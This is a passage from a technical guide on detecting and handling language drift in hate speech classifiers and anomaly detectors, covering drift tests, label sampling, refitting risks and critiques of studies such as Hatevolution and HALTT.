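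Although their F1 fell, both classifiers flagged a larger share of the hateful tweets. They also flagged a larger share of the other tweets, as they would if someone had lowered the threshold. AlBERTo's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful tweets flagged and the share of other tweets left unflagged, rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

Florio and colleagues name the lower share of hateful tweets as a likely factor in the results for the last two months. They also suspect that the annotators may have judged tweets from 2019 inconsistently because they worked with examples from earlier years. If so, labelling drift would account for part of the fall in prevalence. The training and test tweets also differed in length, for a reason unrelated to language. Twitter's software had cut the training tweets off at 140 characters but delivered the test tweets in full, so the training tweets averaged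 24 words and the test tweets 38.

Comparing classifiers on text from the same month is safer, as with the German newspaper. For the February test, Florio and colleagues also trained AlBERTo on the five preceding months, about 10,000 tweets in all. This version had an F1 of 0.429 on hateful tweets, compared with 0.330 for the version trained on old tweets. It had a recall of 54% and a false alarm rate of about 9%.

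Part of that gain is available without any new training. If AlBERTo's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, setting the old version's threshold for a false alarm rate of 9% would give it a recall of about 47%. Training on the recent tweets would then add seven percentage points of recall. The February sample contains only about 172 hateful tweets, so even that difference could be due to chance.

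The October test is better evidence for training on recent data. AlBERTo reached an average F1 of 0.679 over both classes when trained on 1,991 tweets from September, and 0.674 when trained on the 11,000 older tweets. The recent tweets had another advantage, though, because they were complete.

### Prompted language models and the class mix

Newer systems often classify posts by following an instruction, without training on a labelled dataset. In *Hatevolution*, one of them, mT0-large, seemed to get worse at detecting hateful Reddit posts because the share of hateful posts fell. That model is weak, so the best one should be checked for the same effect.

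GPT-4o had the highest average F1. Its scores for 2017 are consistent with a sample of 120 posts, 60 of them hateful, in which it caught 48 of the hateful posts (80% recall) and wrongly flagged 18 of the others (a 30% false alarm rate). This gives an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts. If the same rates had applied in 2022, when about 29% of the posts were hateful, F1 would have been 0.63, compared with the 0.60 the paper reports.

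The small remainder comes from false alarms. In 2022, GPT-4o still caught about 81% of the hateful posts, but it also flagged about 36% of the non-hateful ones, six percentage points more than in 2017. The 2017 sample had only 60 non-hateful posts, so that rise is about one standard error and could easily be chance. These figures give little support to the paper's explanation that the models rely on older associations between words.

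The class shares are inferred from the printed scores. The posts come from a multilingual collection by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. Counting the collection's labels for each year would show whether the inferred shares are right.

Two features of the design also make it hard to see an effect of language change. The published cutoff dates for the models' training data fall between September 2021 and October 2023. Most of the Reddit posts are older, so this is not a time-ordered test of these models. A stricter test would use only posts written after the training data ends. The instruction also asked whether a text was "respectful" or "toxic", and a rude post can be toxic without being hateful, which may partly explain the many false alarms.

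The paper's other experiment is closer to a test of drift. It put words coined between 2020 and 2023 into 341 sentences, but very few of those sentences are hateful. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its verdict, and its average F1 was 0.484. A program that called everything harmless would get that score if about 6% of the sentences were hateful, which is only about 20 of the 341 pairs. The experiment can show that new words change a model's output, but it contains too little hate speech to show whether they help abusers avoid detection.

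### Whether a benchmark can replace the test

*Hatevolution* argues against relying on a published benchmark when an operator has no dated labels. It ranked its 20 systems on four static benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that take no account of time, and compared these rankings with the ones on the Reddit posts and the sentences with new words. Seven of the eight rank correlations are negative, but all eight have a 90% confidence interval that includes zero. Even taken at face value, they don't show that systems with better benchmark results do worse on changing language.

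The scores printed in the paper also contradict the correlations. Ranking the systems by their average F1 gives clearly positive values:

| Static benchmark | Reddit posts, reported | Reddit posts, recalculated | New words, reported | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
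| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The difference is visible without a calculation. FLAN-T5-small, mT0-small and mT0-base are among the five weakest systems both on the Reddit posts and on every static benchmark. Either the paper ranked the systems by something other than the scores it names, or its calculation contains an error.

A static benchmark can help an operator rule out the worst systems, but it is little help in choosing among the better ones, so it can't replace a test on later text. The positive correlations come largely from systems that are weak everywhere. Among the ten systems that did best on the Reddit posts, the rank correlation with HateCheck is −0.13. RoBERTa-dyna-r4 came first on HateCheck with an F1 of 0.95 but ninth on the Reddit posts with 0.59, while GPT-4o scored 0.74 on HateCheck and 0.71 on the Reddit posts. RoBERTa-dyna-r4 was trained on several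 rounds of examples written to fool earlier versions, which may have prepared it better for benchmarks than for ordinary posts.

### The same test for an anomaly detector

The five steps also work for an anomaly detector, with a few changes. The older copy gets a baseline from before the cut-off, and its threshold comes from normal comments of the same period that were not part of the baseline. The second copy gets a baseline and a threshold from the test months. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, an invented result for April 2020 might look like this:

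| | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2019, tested on late 2019 | 1.0% | 15% |
| Baseline from 2019, tested on April 2020 | 8.0% | 22% |
| Baseline from April 2020, tested on April 2020 | 1.1% | 14% |

With the old baseline, the detector seems to catch more hate speech in April than in 2019 only because almost every score has gone up. With the new baseline, both rates return to about their old values, so the problem was the change in normal speech. If recall had been 5% with both baselines, a newer baseline would not have helped, and the operator would have to look for a change in how abusers write.

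AUROC alone is not enough in such a test, because it stays the same if all scores rise by the same amount. A test that uses today's embedding model with a baseline from 2019 would also understate how much a detector built in 2019 would have degraded, because a model trained on text from 2023 already places *Maskenpflicht* near other words for public health rules. An operator who cannot obtain an older embedding model should move the cut-off to a date after the current model's training data end.

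One practical advantage of anomaly detectors is that the operator can estimate their false alarm rate with almost no labels if hate speech is rare. Measuring recall requires hundreds of labelled hateful comments a month. Suppose that 1% of comments are hateful and the detector flags 8% of all comments. The false alarm rate would be 8.1% if it caught none of the hateful comments and 7.1% if it caught all of them, so it is far above the intended 1% in either case.

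The operator can check the false alarm rate every week, even if the labels needed to measure recall are available only once a quarter. At 1,000 comments a week, a rise from 1% to 3% means about 30 false alarms instead of 10, a difference too large to be chance. With a weekly check, the newspaper would have seen the problem in March 2020 well before it showed up in the monthly averages.

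## Find out what has changed

Suppose the detector in the invented stream flagged 17,400 of 1,000,000 posts in March and 52,200 of 1,000,000 in April. If hateful posts account for the whole rise, their number has grown from 10,000 to about 57,000, and precision has risen from 43% to 82%. If a harmless new topic accounts for it, there are still 10,000 hateful posts, and precision has dropped to 14%. More moderators are needed in the first case and a new baseline in the second.

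A changed rule is a third possibility, but it can raise the number of alerts only if people also write differently, because the anomaly score depends only on the text. They might do so if the platform permits an insult that it used to remove. Suppose all 34,800 extra alerts contain that insult. Then 81% of April's alerts are hateful under the old rule, but at most 14% of the same alerts are hateful under the new one.

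### What unlabelled posts can show

If $\pi_t$ is the prevalence, the distribution of all posts is a mixture:

$$p_t(x) = \pi_t\, p_t(x \mid y=1) + (1-\pi_t)\, p_t(x \mid y=0)$$

Posts from two periods are enough to test whether the left side has changed, but finding which part of the right side is responsible requires labels.

A change in $p_t(y \mid x)$ alone is harder still to detect, because the distribution of posts $x$ stays the same. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, any statistic computed from the posts is a function $T(x)$, so its distribution stays the same too. In the paper's simulations of such changes in risk decision systems, every label-free measure stayed exactly the same.

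*Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many label-free methods rely on texts and labels changing together. This assumption is reasonable when a new insult spreads, but it fails when a newspaper's management decides to reject fewer comments, a case Justen and colleagues mention.

Because labeling takes a lot of work, *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes two stages. A test that needs no labels first detects a possible change, and people then label some items to confirm it. But if only the rule has changed, the first stage has nothing to detect and nobody asks for labels. An operator therefore also needs a few labels on a fixed schedule.

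### Newly frequent words

The easiest check is to list words that are common now but were rare or absent before. The operator reduces words to their stems, counts each stem in both periods, divides each count by the total number of words in that period, and sorts the stems by how much their share increased.

Justen and colleagues listed the most frequent new words in the German comments for each two-month period. In the list for March and April 2020, "corona" is followed by "coronavirus" (611 occurrences), "covid" (380), and the stems of "virologist" (316) and "Drosten" (236), the name of the best-known German virologist. A moderator who saw this list next to a jump in alerts could make a good guess at the cause within minutes.

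The list for January and February is less clear. "Kemmerich", the name of a politician whose election with far-right votes caused a scandal, leads it with 227 occurrences. "Hanau", the town where a gunman murdered nine people in a racist attack, has 123, and "nazisau" (Nazi pig) has 51. The counts don't distinguish comments that mourn the Hanau victims from comments that mock them. Some entries may also be the names of users whom others often addressed, such as "jorgemario", which occurs 180 times in March and April.

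A single number can summarise how much the vocabulary has changed. Justen and colleagues ranked the words in each four-month block by a weighted frequency and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between blocks. For $n$ words without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. The correlation fell as the blocks lay further apart in time, and the block from March to June 2020 stood out for its low values.

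Rank correlation is a poor way to find a single new slur. If "mask" rises from last to first in a list of five words and the other four each drop one place, the correlation $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0. The same jump in a list of 3,000 words lowers $\rho$ only to 0.998. An operator who tracks only $\rho$ would notice a pandemic but could overlook a word that one group of abusers has just adopted, so the list is worth reading too.

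Neither check notices a word that keeps its spelling and frequency but changes its meaning. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, therefore measure three kinds of drift separately:

- **Vocabulary drift** is the average surprise of a text's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, given their frequencies in the training data. This is the toy detector's score without the grammatical words.
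- **Structural drift** is the surprise of the sequence of word classes, whatever the words are.
- **Semantic drift** compares the embeddings of the same word in the new text and in the training data. A language model computes these embeddings from the surrounding words, so "sick" gets a different one in a hospital than in praise of a salamander.

On product reviews and a reasoning task, these measures predicted the accuracy of supervised classifiers on new data with 16.8% less error on average than earlier measures. They were much worse at identifying which texts a classifier would get wrong. In one example, they predicted overall accuracy to within 0.9 percentage points, but their ranking of individual texts had an AUROC of only 0.53.

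### Tests on scores and embeddings

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. For anomaly scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a natural choice:

1. Draw a random sample of posts from each period and score them with the same, unchanged detector.
2. For every value $z$, calculate the share of old scores and the share of new scores below $z$.
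3. Take the largest difference between the two shares.
4. Report a change if that difference is larger than chance would explain. With 1,000 posts in each sample and a 5% significance level, the limit is about 0.061.

If every normal post in the invented stream scores 0.5 higher, the largest difference between the two curves is about 0.2, and the test will almost certainly detect it. If only 5% of normal posts turn to a new topic, as in the earlier example with 46,500 false alarms, the largest difference is 0.043. The test would probably miss this change, even though it multiplies false alarms almost fivefold, because the test compares the whole distribution and the extra false alarms are all in the tail. Counting the posts above the threshold works better here, since a sample of 1,000 normal posts would contain about 47 of them instead of 10.

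Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million posts from each period, the limit falls to 0.002, and a rise of 0.005 in the average score reaches it. That rise would increase false alarms by little more than 1%, which no moderator would notice.

Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so they need a different test. A common one, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity among old posts to the average among new posts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new posts. If those averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To see whether that could be chance, the operator shuffles the dates many times and recalculates. If 1% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

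*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) applies this test to embeddings of the texts a deployed model receives, and also identifies the texts that probably caused the difference. However, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same data.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many combinations of tests and representations. The experiments used altered pictures of digits and objects, so the figures are only a rough guide for text. Running Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of an existing supervised classifier worked best overall, which is encouraging for an operator who already has scores. The table gives the share of simulated changes that this method detected.

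| Share of pictures altered | 100 new pictures | 1,000 new pictures | 10,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

A new topic in a comment section will often affect fewer than 10% of comments, so a test on a hundred comments is close to useless for detecting it.

A significant result can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which did not hurt the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, blame such false alarms on tests that ignore the classifier. They instead count the items that fall in the region where the classifier is unsure, and report far fewer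 false alarms than with tests on the features. For an anomaly detector, the equivalent would be to count the posts that score close to the threshold.

### A classifier that tells old posts from new ones

The operator can also train a supervised classifier to predict which period a post comes from. Nobody has to label the posts by hand, because every post has a date. The operator trains the classifier on half the posts from each period and tests it on the other half. If it does better than chance on the test half, the periods differ. With 1,000 test posts, an accuracy of about 53% is enough to show a difference.

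With equal numbers of posts from each period, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above

$$\frac{1 + d_{TV}}{2}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the old and new posts. If 5% of the April posts are about masks, none of the older ones are, and nothing else has changed, the limit is 52.5%. Even a perfect classifier would then pass the test on 1,000 posts only about half the time. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, this method detected 21% of the changes with 100 new pictures and 67% with 10,000.

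It has the advantage of producing examples. The operator sorts the new posts by how confidently the classifier dated them to April and reads the top fifty, which will show whether people are asking about masks or blaming an ethnic group for the virus. Rabanser and colleagues also have people label those examples, and they treat the change as harmful if the original model does badly on them.

That is a reasonable warning sign, but it gives a biased estimate of the detector's overall performance. The posts that look newest are by definition untypical, and a detector may do badly on them while its overall false alarm rate has barely changed. The classifier may also pick up something unrelated to language. For example, it could date many of Florio and colleagues' Italian tweets by length alone, because Twitter's software had cut off only the older ones.

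### How many posts to label

To distinguish a wave of hate from a harmless topic, the moderator needs to know the precision of April's alerts, and that takes surprisingly few labels. For 400 random alerts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five percentage points. At ten seconds each, the labelling takes just over an hour. A precision of 82% and one of 14% are so far apart that even 50 alerts would settle the matter.

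Missed hateful posts are much harder to count. In the invented stream before any drift, about 2,500 of the 982,600 unflagged posts are hateful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain two or three hateful ones on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. If the moderator finds two, the true number of missed posts could be from about 240 to 7,100, so recall could be from 51% to 97%. Estimating the number to within 20% would take about 39,000 labels, or 109 hours of reading.

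Stratified sampling reduces the work by concentrating labels where missed posts are more likely. The operator divides the unflagged posts into bands by anomaly score, samples each band separately, and weights the results by band size. The table shows how this might work with 1,000 labels.

| Score | Posts in the band | Hateful posts in the band | Posts labelled | Hateful posts found, on average |
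|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.326 | 58,100 | 1,830 | 400 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 239,900 | 610 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Below 0.5 | 684,600 | 60 | 200 | 0.02 |

Each hateful post found in the top band stands for 145 posts, and each one in the middle band for 600. If the moderator finds 13 in the top band and one in the middle, the estimate is $13 \times 145 + 600 \approx 2{,}500$. The standard error is about 910, compared with 1,570 for a plain random sample. A plain random sample would need about 2,900 labels to do as well.

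The gain depends on how well the score separates hateful posts from the rest. With the gap of 0.74 standard deviations that matches the Stormfront results, the best possible division of labels among these bands reduces the standard error by only about 4%, because hateful posts are spread across all of them. An operator with a weak detector should form the bands with something else, such as the output of a supervised classifier or the number of user complaints. Every band still needs some labels, because if abusers switch to ordinary words, their posts move to the lowest band, and an operator who has stopped labeling that band will miss them.

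### Old words with new meanings

*Maskenpflicht* stood out because nobody had written it before. *Hatevolution* includes three kinds of new vocabulary: entirely new expressions, words built from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling", and old words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. On average, the language models in its test changed their classifications most often for words built from existing ones.

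Old words that gain a hateful sense are harder to find. "Gammon", a kind of ham, has become a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* describes this as a change of meaning, topic and polarity at once. Some terms for Asian communities changed only in polarity, becoming more offensive during the pandemic.

*Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma et al., 2022) searched for words that gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020. An operator can do the same by comparing a word's embeddings across two periods, as in the measure of semantic drift. The signal is weak if the old meaning remains common. Suppose that two uses of "gammon" are on average 0.2 apart when the meaning is the same and 0.6 apart when it differs. If 10% of recent uses are insults and none of the older ones were, the average distance between old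 and new uses is 0.24, only slightly more than the 0.20 expected without any change. Labelling 100 recent posts that contain the word would be a more reliable check.

Reclaimed slurs change in the other direction, becoming less abusive. A word count can't distinguish this from a rise in abuse, because the slur becomes more frequent in both cases. Here too, someone has to read a sample, preferably someone from the community concerned.

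Some changes are deliberate. Abusers use everyday words as code because filters let those words through and because they can deny the meaning. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that predefined word lists therefore go out of date, missing new abuse and flagging harmless text.

But some hateful speech changes slowly. In *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Hemphill compared about a million posts from Stormfront and from "alt-right" Twitter accounts with ordinary Reddit comments, all from 2015 to 2021. The white supremacists swore less than other users. They often wrote of groups in the plural ("Jews", "whites") and put "white" in front of words such as "power". Their main complaints stayed the same from year to year, and their style was similar on both sites, which suggests they were not adapting it to Twitter's moderators. Averages over so many posts could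 hide a new code word used by a small group, just as a rank correlation can. Still, for this kind of hate speech, changes in what everyone else writes may be the bigger problem.

### HALTT, a lexicon of words that became insults

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a list of English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense. They checked candidates against two collections of text. The older contains about 50 million articles from American newspapers between 1770 and 1964. The newer, from 2001 to 2024, consists mostly of posts from extremist forums, plus about three million comments and tweets from labelled datasets.

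They began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words and narrowed them down in five steps:

1. They kept singular words of at least four letters with a suitable entry in Wiktionary, the online dictionary, which left 6,696.
2. They required at least one neutral and one derogatory sense, no more than 30 definitions, and at least four occurrences in each collection. They also dropped words with over 100,000 occurrences in total. This left 2,503.
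3. A small language model read each word's definitions without seeing the word and judged whether they included both an offensive and a harmless sense. It accepted 522.
4. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 sorted those words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words that were offensive to only one of the two linguists counted as changed. Each model did this ten times, and 23 words turned up at least once for both models.
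5. The researchers read examples and removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

The remaining 19 words include "snowflake", "karen", "curry" and "scab", but not "gammon". Together they have 117 senses, 73 of them neutral and 44 derogatory.

Franzese and colleagues conclude that a word's harmless sense usually survives alongside the insult. This matters to moderators because a filter that blocks "snowflake", for example, will also block posts about the weather. As a finding about language, though, it is partly a result of the method, since a word without a harmless sense could not get past the second step.

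The word counts add little support. "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern collection, but these counts combine references to weather with insults. Newspaper articles also tend to be longer than forum posts, so raw counts are hard to compare. The table of counts covers only 18 words. It omits "ratchet" and lists "knocker" where the table of senses has "knacker", a different word.

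The selection was also unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of different models shared about 5%. As a safeguard, the researchers tracked five words they already knew had changed, and all five survived. But the instructions for the historical role gave one of them, "snowflake", as an example of a word that was not offensive at the time, so its survival proves little.

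Every word on the list went from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspapers seldom printed insults while extremist forums are full of them. The same imbalance makes some changes look more recent than they are. "Swine" and "wench", for example, were insults long before 1770. An operator also can't use the list to find out when a word became derogatory, because the collections contain nothing between 1964 and 2001.

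HALTT is most useful as a source of test sentences. An operator could collect 50 recent posts about snow and 50 that use "snowflake" as an insult, and see which the detector flags. Franzese and colleagues suggest this kind of test but have not run it on any detector.

### When the judges change

None of the checks on words and scores can detect a change in how people judge the same posts. *Hatevolution* cites research showing that concepts of harm have broadened over the past 50 years, so annotators today may label remarks as hateful that earlier annotators would not have.

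The remedy is to have people judge old posts again. The text is identical, so a systematic difference in the labels must come from the judges or their rules. Suppose moderators relabel 200 posts from last year without knowing which ones are old. They change three labels from harmless to hateful and 17 from hateful to harmless. If the moderators were just inconsistent, changes in both directions should be about equally common. A split as uneven as 17 to 3 would then occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the moderators have become more lenient. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

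*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two annotators mark passages they found annoying and included hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of 80 repeated passages, and the second to 67. The second annotator found 5.6% of one group of passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Only two of this annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is too few to show whether the standard had shifted. Annoying prose is very different from hate speech, but a moderation team with the same increase would report that hate had nearly doubled.

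A new rule can have a similar effect. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students judged posts against legal definitions of hate speech, which allowed a comparison between the share of hateful posts under those definitions and the share under earlier ones. The students' agreement in the first round was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect, so even trained people with written definitions often disagreed.

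A platform that has just rewritten its rules can separate the effect of the new rules from changes in moderators' own standards by having two groups of moderators relabel the same posts from last year, one using the old rules and one using the new. If the groups are otherwise alike, differences between their labels reflect the new rules. If the old-rules group's labels differ from last year's, the moderators' own standards have changed.

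## Update the detector without teaching it that hate is normal

A fixed baseline goes out of date, so once the newspaper knows that harmless questions about masks caused the extra alerts, it could refit the detector on comments from April 2020. But nobody has labelled those comments, and some of them are hateful. A detector refitted on recent unlabelled text treats whatever has become common as normal, including abuse.

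Suppose that *Maskenpflicht* and a newly coined slur each make up one in 10,000 words in April's comments. Under the 2019 baseline, a ten-word comment with three uses of either word scores 9.0, above the toy detector's threshold of 8. After a refit on April's comments, each use scores 9.2 instead of 13.8, so the comment scores 7.6 and passes. The refit removes the false alarm on *Maskenpflicht* but also the correct alert on the slur, because the detector scores words only by how often they occur.

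### A threshold taken from all recent posts

Resetting only the threshold carries the same risk. In the invented stream, normal posts have a mean score of 0 and hateful posts a mean of 3. Suppose the operator sets the threshold $t$ at the 99th percentile of all recent posts, hateful ones included. With a prevalence of $\pi$, the threshold solves

$$(1-\pi)\,(1-\Phi(t)) + \pi\,(1-\Phi(t-3)) = 0.01$$

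The table compares this with a threshold taken from normal posts only.

| Threshold taken from | Prevalence | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Missed per million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal posts only | 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 43% | 2,500 |
| All recent posts | 1% | 2.67 | 63% | 63% | 3,700 |
| Normal posts only | 5% | 2.33 | 75% | 80% | 12,500 |
| All recent posts | 5% | 3.85 | 20% | 99% | 40,100 |

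A detector that always flags the top 1% of posts produces 10,000 alerts per million, whatever people write. If 50,000 of the posts are hateful, it cannot catch more than a fifth of them, even with a perfect ranking. Moderators would have the same workload as before and nearly every alert would be correct, so they would have little reason to suspect that the detector was missing at least 40,000 hateful posts.

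### A vetted sample of normal posts

The operator can avoid this loss by having people remove the hateful posts first. At a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 recent posts contains about 50 hateful ones. Reading the sample takes just under three hours at ten seconds per post and leaves about 950 normal posts. That is enough to set a rough threshold: the false alarm rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%, which corresponds to a recall between 66% and 81%.

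The readers also have to be careful. If they miss one hateful post in five, about 1% of the remaining sample is hateful, and recall is 62%, about the same as with an unvetted sample in which 1% of posts are hateful.

A larger sample gives a more exact threshold, and nobody has to read all of it. The threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of normal posts, so the operator can sort 10,000 posts by score and have a moderator read from the top until they have found about 95 normal ones. If 5% of the posts are hateful, the moderator will read about 470 posts, 375 of them hateful, which takes about 80 minutes, compared with 28 hours for all 10,000.

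Moderators who check every alert already do most of this work. The operator only has to put the posts they clear back into the sample. If the operator instead leaves out every flagged post, the first refit loses the highest-scoring 1% of normal posts. The new threshold is the 99th percentile of what is left, which about 2% of normal posts exceed, and about 3% exceed the one after that. After twelve monthly refits, the false alarm rate would be about 12%. Leaving out flagged posts also keeps a harmless new topic out of the baseline, because the detector flags most posts about it.

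Vetting the baseline takes more work than vetting the threshold because a hateful post in ordinary words can have any score. Five stored copies of a hateful comment are enough for a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=5$ to give the next identical comment a score of zero. An operator who cannot read every stored post can at least remove duplicates and limit how many posts come from any one account, so that a small group cannot make its own abuse look normal.

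### How quickly to forget

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) divides an adaptive system into four parts. The memory determines which data the model learns from, the learning part updates the model, and the other two parts estimate its errors and detect changes. The survey covers supervised learning, not novelty detection, but an operator of an anomaly detector faces the same choices about which data the model should learn from.

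With a **sliding window**, the detector learns only from recent data, such as the last 30 days, and discards data as soon as it is older than that. According to Gama and colleagues, a short window adapts faster than a long one but performs worse in stable periods.

For hate speech, the length of the window also determines how long a campaign of abuse must last before the detector stops flagging it. Suppose the operator refits the toy detector every day and all comments have ten words. From today, one comment in 300 uses a new slur three times, so the slur makes up one in 1,000 words. The detector stops flagging those comments after ten days if the window is a year, and after one day if the window is 30 days.

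**Down-weighting** forgets gradually. It keeps all the old texts but gives a text that is $j$ days old the weight

$$w_j = e^{-\lambda j}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. If the weight halves every 180 days, the toy detector accepts the slur after about a week. Comments from last year's carnival still have a quarter of their original weight, which helps when carnival comes round again. Gama and colleagues point out that recent data is not always the most relevant, since old topics can return.

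The survey also distinguishes blind updates, which happen without a sign of change, from informed ones, which follow a detected change. A blind monthly refit could fall in the middle of a campaign against an ethnic group. With an informed update, the detected change at least gives someone a reason to read the new posts before refitting.

One design in the survey, by Bach and Maloof, runs two classifiers side by side. A stable one, trained on a long history, makes the predictions, while a reactive one, trained on a short recent window, is used to detect when the stable one is out of date. An operator could do the same with an old and a new baseline. Posts that the old baseline flags and the new one accepts have become normal, so reading a hundred of them before switching to the new baseline would show whether they are about masks or contain a slur.

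The table compares the main ways to update a detector. The first three suit anomaly detectors, the next two require a supervised classifier, and further pretraining can be used with either.

| Update | Main advantage | Main risk | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset only the threshold | Needs only a few hundred checked posts | The detector still ranks posts by the old baseline | The false alarm rate is back on target, but recall has fallen |
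| Sliding window | Follows changes in topic without labels | Lasting abuse enters the baseline | A known slur disappears from the alerts while people still use it |
| Down-weighting old text | Keeps some memory of seasonal topics | Abuse enters the baseline, and outdated text lingers | Alerts for a known slur fade over several weeks |
| Retraining on new labels | Can follow new rules as well as new words | Labels are expensive, and moderators may disagree | The new model misses older kinds of abuse |
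| Active learning, in which the classifier picks the posts to label | Needs fewer labels | It never asks about posts that it misjudges with confidence | A random sample contains abuse of a kind that nobody has labelled |
| Further pretraining on recent text | Needs no labels | The language model learns new names that do not help to identify hate | Word prediction improves, but classification does not |

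Active learning is particularly weak against coded language. The hypothetical classifier from the earlier example gives a post with a new slur a less than 5% probability of being hateful, so a program that selects only posts near 50% for labeling would never select it.

### When moderators label only the alerts

Gama and colleagues note that if true labels are easy to get, nobody needs automated predictions. A newspaper whose moderators read every comment already gets a vetted sample, but it has little use for a detector. Once it relies on the detector, moderators read mainly the comments it flags, so the newspaper gets few labels for the rest.

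In the invented stream, that leaves 17,400 labelled posts, of which 43% are hateful, compared with 1% of all posts. The 2,500 hateful posts the detector missed never get a label, so recall measured on the labelled posts is 100% however many it misses. The 9,900 labelled normal posts are the strangest normal posts in the stream, so a supervised classifier trained on them would have almost no examples of ordinary conversation.

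The problem gets worse with each round of training. If a classifier doesn't flag a new slur, nobody labels it, and the next version misses it too. An anomaly detector helps because it gives the new slur a higher anomaly score, so moderators see it and can label it for the classifier. Neither system helps if abusers use familiar words instead.

Breaking the loop requires labels for some posts that nobody flagged. If the operator chooses post $i$ for labelling with a known probability $q_i$, the number of hateful posts in the stream can be estimated as

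$$\hat{H} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

where the sum runs over the labelled posts. Moderators read every alert, so an alert counts once. If they also read 1,000 of the 982,600 unflagged posts, each hateful one they find counts as 983. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy, as the previous section showed, because such a sample contains only two or three hateful posts. A year of monthly samples would yield about 30. That is too few to train a classifier, but enough to notice a kind of abuse that never appears among the alerts.

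User complaints are another source of labels from outside the detector's feedback loop. They can supply examples of hate speech but not an unbiased count of it, because nobody knows how likely a user is to report a given post.

### Recent text or recent labels

The published studies on updating hate speech detectors use supervised classifiers, word lists and prompted language models. They show which kinds of new information help, but none refits an anomaly detector.

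Unlabelled text is easy to collect, so it would be convenient if training on it could keep a model up to date. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested this on the Reddit comments described earlier, where the task is to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. Before training BERT on labelled comments, they trained it to predict hidden words in a million unlabelled comments from two news forums. One version used unlabelled comments from all 36 months, and the other used unlabelled comments from the same month as the test comments.

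The table gives the average F1 from Röttger's thesis for classifiers trained on 20,000 labelled comments. Guessing would score about 20.

| Unlabelled text for further pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| From all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| From the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Recent labels give the 5% gain described earlier, or about 2.2 points of F1. Choosing unlabelled text from the test month adds at most 0.1 points. Recent labels may help more in practice, because the "all months" data include the test month and later ones, which an operator with an outdated classifier would not have.

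The language model did learn new vocabulary from the recent text. For example, it became much better at predicting hidden parts of "Kavanaugh" in text from October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed him as a Supreme Court judge, and of "2019-nCov" in text from February 2020. But supporters and opponents of Donald Trump both wrote about Kavanaugh, so learning the name did not help the model tell their forums apart. Röttger expects such pretraining to help more with a new slur that occurs mostly in hateful posts, such as "Kungflu".

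An anomaly detector that uses language-model surprise as its score could benefit from what failed to help the classifier. Training the model on text about Kavanaugh will lower the surprise score of his name, whichever side mentions him, and that would reduce false alarms. Training on text that contains a new slur would lower the slur's score too, so the refitting dilemma remains.

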